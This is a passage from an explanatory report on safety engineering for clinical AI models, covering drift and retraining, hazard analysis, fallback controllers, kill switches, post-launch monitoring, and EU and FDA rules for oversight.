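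These results seem to contradict those of Vaid and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. Williams and colleagues ran their model on past records, so its predictions could not change who was admitted, and β in Hardt's equation was zero. It would probably stay small in real use, because opening more beds rarely changes whether a patient needs one, although physicians may admit more borderline patients when beds are free. Vaid and colleagues built in a strong effect of predictions on outcomes but probably had little drift to correct, since shuffling the patients' admission dates barely changed their results.

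Drift makes a sepsis model in daily use less accurate if nobody retrains it, but retraining it on raw records lets its own successes distort it. Determining which effect is stronger requires an estimate of β. So far, the best evidence on both effects comes from simulations and old records rather than from models that hospitals have used and retrained for years.

Some apparent drift may come from changes in record-keeping. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted risks became less accurate over time for delirium and sepsis, which the researchers identified from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. They did not see the same shift for kidney injury, which they identified from laboratory values. They suspect that coding habits changed, though they did not test this. Retraining on such codes would teach a model the new habits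 even if the patients had not changed.

An update can also improve a model on average and still leave some patients worse off. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compared ordinary retraining with an update that also gave the model laboratory results. In one experiment, the model flagged the 20% of visits it ranked highest. Among patients without laboratory results who were later admitted, the share it flagged fell by between 72% and 80% in each of the five racial groups. Among such patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, the share fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

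Keeping the old model and adding a laboratory term didn't help, because patients with results still moved ahead of those without. The researchers largely solved the problem by adjusting the list of alerts instead of the model. Without such a correction, the update could start a self-amplifying loop. Patients without laboratory results would trigger fewer alerts, so staff would have less reason to order tests for them, and the next model would again have little information about patients like them.

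## Which design and management choices make a loop safer?

A model update can push patients down the list even when the model, the laboratory and the staff all work correctly. Engineers have methods for finding such problems before launch, and designers and hospitals can limit the damage from any that engineers miss. Some automatic limits have a good record, but the case for most management practices rests on reasoning and on surveys of how often hospitals skip them.

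### Listing the unsafe actions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen without any part breaking. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. The aircraft's software, which blocks reverse thrust in flight, therefore kept it blocked on the runway. The pilots expected reverse thrust to work and increased engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

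The analysis has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an avoidable death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a deteriorating patient who gets no treatment. They then draw the controllers (people or software), the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. Next, they ask how each action could be unsafe: not taken when needed, taken when it does harm, taken too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might act, or fail to act, in these ways.

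*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applies STPA to radiotherapy that adjusts during treatment, and its list of hazards includes the possibility that adapting the treatment brings no benefit. The hazard list for a ward alert should include a similar entry, because the alert takes up nurses' time even if it does no other harm. The table applies the third step to the ward example.

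| Controller and action | Not given | Given when it does harm | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts the nurse and physician | The score stays at 52 because the last blood pressure reading is four hours old | An alert about a patient already in treatment draws the nurse away from a sicker one | The alert arrives after the patient has collapsed | Does not apply, since an alert is a single event |
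| Clinicians give fluids | The nurse and physician each expect the other to act | The patient's heart can't cope with the fluid | A second dose goes in before the first has taken effect | The infusion runs on after blood pressure has recovered |
| Managers raise the alert threshold | Nurses keep getting more alerts than they can answer | Nobody has checked which patients the new threshold misses | The change takes effect mid-shift without warning | A threshold meant for a busy winter stays all year |

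Many of these actions would be reasonable if the controller's picture of the situation were correct. Leveson and Thomas call this picture the process model. In the first row, the software's data about the patient are four hours old. In the second row, the nurse wrongly believes that the physician is dealing with the alert. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes of unsafe actions, including missing, wrong or delayed feedback, inaccurate measurements, and conflicting actions by two controllers.

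Designers can make a loop safer by working out what information each controller needs and which feedback would provide it. On the ward, the screen could show the age of the oldest vital sign behind each score, and an alert could stay open until one named person accepts it. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers act in parallel, each may leave a problem to the other. Stanford alerts the nurse and the physician together, which carries this risk, though their meeting should reduce it.

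A safeguard is also a controller, so analysts have to repeat the hazard analysis after adding one. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software that uses machine learning, gives the example of a check on a model's output that suppresses correct answers.

### Does the analysis prevent harm?

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the older methods found, plus many more, and cost less. Leveson invented STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Analysts using the older methods mostly look at how each component or step could fail. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, they score each possible failure by how likely, severe and hard to detect it is.

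*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies. Three-quarters used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and 10% used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). One study applied both methods to the same kind of precise, high-dose radiotherapy and listed 132 failure modes with FMEA, compared with 83 unsafe actions and 472 causal scenarios with STPA. These counts measure different things, and a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a safer clinic. Another STPA study identified 118 unsafe actions and 267 scenarios but recommended no fixes.

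The review covered safety recommendations rather than reductions in harm, so it can't show whether patients became safer. It also found that the recommended fixes tended to increase the department's workload. Ten fixes that each took two minutes per patient per day would add ten hours of daily staff time on a 30-patient ward. On a ward that already has too many alerts, a fix that removes work is therefore more useful than one that adds a check.

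### Following each exchange between person and machine

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw the person and the AI system as two OODA loops, mark every point where information passes between them, and ask what could go wrong at each. They check the AI system's output for accuracy, bias, variation between repeated answers, sensitivity to small changes, treatment of uncertainty, and performance on unusual inputs. They also ask whether the person uses the output as its designer intended.

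Their example is an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The inspiration was a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the imaginary system, small changes in the data could make the recommended order change constantly, or the controller might not understand it in time. As a result, a controller who repeatedly can't follow the advice may start to ignore it or accept it without understanding it.

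One remedy for constant changes is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. If a patient's score alternates between 64 and 66, a single threshold of 65 starts a new alert at every second score. With hysteresis, the software could start an alert at 65 and end it only when the score falls below 60.

STPA starts with a harmful action and works back to its causes, while Larwood and colleagues start with an exchange of information and trace causes and effects in both directions. Their method should be better at finding advice that is correct but useless to a busy person. It may miss hazards that involve no exchange, such as a blood pressure reading that nobody took. Larwood and colleagues illustrated the method but did not test whether it prevents failures. A hospital could use both, perhaps starting with STPA because it covers managers and treatments as well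 as the screen.

### A simple controller that takes over

Analysis before launch will miss some failures, especially in an AI model whose behaviour nobody can fully check. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed, deals with this by pairing a complex controller, such as an AI model, with a simple one that engineers can check. A switch lets the complex controller run the system only while the simple one could still bring it to safety. Engineers then have to verify the simple controller and the switch, but not the complex controller.

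At each check, the software works out where the system could be by the time the simple controller takes effect, whatever the complex controller does until then. If the simple controller might be unable to prevent harm from there, it takes over now. Suppose an AI model drives a shuttle bus with a top speed *v*, and the simple controller only brakes. For an obstacle that isn't moving, the switching condition is

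distance to obstacle ≤ *v* × *T* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*) + *e*

Here *T* is the time until the next check plus the time the brakes need to respond, *a* is the deceleration, and *e* is the largest error in the measured distance. With a top speed of 15 metres per second, *T* of 0.4 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and an error of up to 2 metres, the simple controller must take over at about 27 metres (6 + 18.75 + 2).

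A cautious switch also takes over when nothing is wrong. If the bus checks ten times a second and one check in 100,000 gives a false emergency, it makes an unnecessary emergency stop about once every three hours. Passengers may fall during these stops, and the car behind may hit the bus. If the AI model would cause one crash in 10,000 hours without the switch, the switch makes about 3,600 unnecessary stops for each crash it prevents. It therefore reduces harm overall only if a stop does less than 1/3,600 of the harm of a crash.

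Waiting for confirmation reduces false stops, but the vehicle needs more distance to stop. A one-second wait would add 15 metres, so the bus would have to start reacting from about 42 metres away. Uber's test car in Tempe didn't have enough room for both its one-second wait and the braking.

The best evidence for this kind of takeover comes from the F-16's collision avoidance system. Medicine has fewer simple controllers that engineers can prove safe. If the inputs to an AI ward score are missing or implausible, a hospital could fall back on the usual criteria for calling a rapid response team, such as a heart rate above 130. These criteria are easier to check than a 31-input formula, but nobody can prove that they keep every patient safe. A takeover also fails if the switch that triggers it relies on the same faulty sensor as the AI model.

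### Limits on repetition and missing data

A loop needs a limit on repetition, even when the repeated decision is to do nothing. The original MCAS had no such limit, but some of Medtronic's earlier insulin pumps did. When the glucose reading was low and the user did not respond, the pump stopped insulin for at most two hours, then resumed the normal background dose for four hours even if the reading was still low. If the sensor was stuck at a false low, the user would still get two-thirds of the background insulin rather than none.

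Some insulin pumps stop delivery for up to two hours when a sensor reads low glucose. In a 2013 trial with 247 patients, pumps with this feature reduced low glucose at night without raising HbA1c. The trial tested the whole feature, so it doesn't show how much the two-hour limit contributed. The limit also adds a risk, because insulin delivery resumes after two hours even if the user's glucose is still low.

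A missing reading is easier to recognise than a wrong one, but the designer still has to decide how the system should respond. Many automated insulin systems return to a preset background dose after losing the sensor signal for some time, often 20 or 30 minutes. The preset dose is less accurate than a working loop, but safer than continuing with a large dose chosen from old data. These returns can also burden users. Medtronic's first hybrid system often switched to manual operation and asked users for extra blood tests, and many people stopped using its automatic mode.

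When a ward score stops receiving data, the system usually gives no alert. This is a poor default if clinicians find the lack of an alert reassuring, which Karraz and Shahin think is most likely when staff are busy and trust the software. A score based on vital signs that are more than a few hours old should therefore disappear from the screen or carry a clear warning. A hospital that adds this feature also has to decide who will take the missing readings, or they may still not be taken.

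### Running silently before launch

In a silent run, the model processes real patients' data, but clinicians don't see its alerts. Staff can then compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. This is also the last time the hospital can measure the model's accuracy on data that the alerts haven't affected.

The silent run has to be long enough to estimate accuracy. If 20 of 100 silent alerts are correct, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. Estimating sensitivity with similar precision requires about 100 patients who deteriorate, or 2,000 patients if 5% deteriorate. Four 30-bed wards with an average stay of five days admit about 24 patients a day, so they would need 12 weeks. Duke Regional Hospital's three-month test was therefore about the right length for a first estimate.

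A silent run can't show how staff will respond, so a hospital has to learn this after launch, preferably on a few wards first. If a fault affects one patient in 500, a first stage with 100 patients has an 18% chance of including at least one case, compared with 95% for a stage with 1,500 patients. A week without problems on one ward is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a small first stage can expose obvious faults, such as alerts going to the wrong phone. Launching on wards in random order, as SCREEN did, also helps researchers measure the effect on patients.

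Hospitals often start without these preparations. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of US hospitals were using AI imaging tools in 2022, and few of them did comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI systems in the UK's National Health Service. At launch or the start of the pilot, the hospitals had completed more of the work on data protection and purchasing than on staff readiness, local testing, monitoring and rules for stopping. Two systems are too few to generalise from, and the researchers did not check whether different people would score the checklist the same way.

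### Named owners and tested shutdowns

Somebody has to be responsible for acting on what monitoring finds. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) writes that hospitals and suppliers do not always clearly assign responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI, and proposes assigning it for every stage of a system's life. The responsible person also needs written criteria and a deputy, or the hospital's standards will change whenever that person leaves or goes on holiday. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes a study that found three styles of governance, including one in which a single person decides whether to use a model and has no consistent requirements for evaluating it.

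The owner also needs a way to turn the system off. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals track software versions and be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some US hospital groups now design the off switch before launch. Both sources support the practice with professional judgement rather than tests.

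Turning off a faulty system is usually faster than recognizing the fault and finding someone with authority to act. Suppose a fault sends ten wrong pages an hour. If staff take an hour to suspect the software, two hours to find somebody with authority to stop it, and five minutes to turn it off, about 30 of the 31 wrong pages go out before anyone reaches the switch. In the AWS outage, finding the faulty response also took far longer than switching it off. A useful drill therefore starts with a puzzling symptom and measures the time until the system is off.

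The drill should also cover what staff do next. The ward needs a clear message that the alerts have stopped, a return to more frequent manual checks for some patients, and a rule for deciding when the system is safe to restart.

### Incidents that nobody can report

Incident reports work best when a device visibly does something wrong. Karraz and Shahin argue that if a nurse misses a deteriorating patient because a low score seemed reassuring, the report will describe a human omission and may not mention the software. This is a hypothesis, but it follows from how such forms work, since staff use them to record what happened and the software did nothing visibly wrong.

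A gradual loss of accuracy is also hard to report. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an analysis of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database from 2010 to 2023. The researchers concluded that the database could not be used to properly assess the devices' safety, partly because a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, says that ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, now lets healthcare providers report AI-related risks too. This should bring in more warnings, but somebody still has to notice a problem before reporting it. Incident reports therefore complement statistical charts, which can detect a decline that can't be seen in any one patient.

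### Does oversight end at launch?

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that none of the 12 studies in a review of clinical AI in use described a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. The article doesn't name the review or who wrote it, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight. The finding is worth following up but isn't yet established.

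The headline also overstates the finding, since a hospital may supervise a system without describing this in a paper. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a separate review of how clinicians take part in AI projects, found that published descriptions were inconsistent and often selective. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none that described continuing oversight would be compatible with a rate of up to about 22% among all such studies.

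Another review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, adds evidence of the gap in reporting. Only two of its 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with or overrode the AI's recommendations. Without override figures, an outsider can't tell whether clinicians checked the advice carefully or accepted all of it.

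### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Suppliers must also collect performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents. Organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

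The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for many high-risk systems and August 2, 2027, for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Afdideh and colleagues point out that medical AI must also meet the EU's separate medical device rules, which already require suppliers to monitor devices after sale.

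In the United States, a manufacturer can write a predetermined change control plan specifying which future changes it may make and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, changes within it need no new application. This shortens the delay in the learning loop, because the manufacturer can correct a failing model without waiting for another review. The EU's AI Act also allows predetermined changes without a new assessment, but Afdideh and colleagues say the EU has no equivalent approval process and that it is still unclear which changes count as substantial.

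The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in use, collect feedback from users, and have ways to override a system, shut it down and recover from incidents.

Afdideh and colleagues argue that neither the FDA's plans nor the AI Act specifies which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an older version. Their software, AEGIS, is one attempt to fill this gap. It tests every new version of a model on the same fixed set of patients, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate alarm indicates whether the version already in use is at risk, which is useful because rejecting a bad update doesn't help patients if the current version is also failing.

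AEGIS worked mostly as intended when Afdideh and colleagues tested it on deliberately altered sepsis data. It sent one version of the model for review because sensitivity had fallen from 72.3% to 70.2%, more than the permitted 1.5 points, but it approved the next version, which had a sensitivity of 69.7%. Approval evidently depends on more than this comparison, so a hospital would need to test the approval rules as carefully as the model.

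In a test without artificial changes, AEGIS had to detect when a batch of patients came from a different hospital than the original one. It raised no false alarms, and it detected every batch from the other hospital when batches had at least 500 patients. But it monitors only the model's inputs, so it would miss a change in outcomes caused by the alerts themselves.

### Useful duties or a signature

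One reason to monitor AI medical devices after sale is that little is known about them beforehand. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

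Faults also appear after authorisation. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 authorised AI devices, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so early monitoring is valuable, but a duty that ended after a year would miss more than half of them. These figures show that there are faults to find, but not that legal duties reduce harm. It is less clear how to find the faults, since *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied.

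Requiring human oversight is a more doubtful safeguard than requiring data collection. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. It argues that clinicians who are short of time or attention can't be relied on to supervise opaque software while treating patients. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, similarly argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians.

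Suppose a physician receives 80 AI outputs in a shift and needs three minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take four hours. With one hour available, the physician can check 20 properly or spend 45 seconds on each. If the rule requires a signature on every output, the physician will probably choose the shorter checks, and the records will look the same as if every check had been thorough. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues missed the AI's decline even though classifying the recordings was their only task.

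*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching oversight to the risk. Staff could audit administrative uses afterwards, while diagnosis and treatment would need stronger checks in advance and a clear way to pass on concerns. In the example, the physician could spend the hour on the 20 riskiest outputs, and someone else could audit a sample of the rest.

Regulators could also ask for evidence that oversight works. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into luggage scans to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could similarly plant wrong AI recommendations in simulated cases. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate would plausibly lie between 36% and 81%, so the hospital would have to combine many such tests before drawing conclusions. Reviewers may also be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested, which is why airports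 mix the fictitious weapons in with real luggage.
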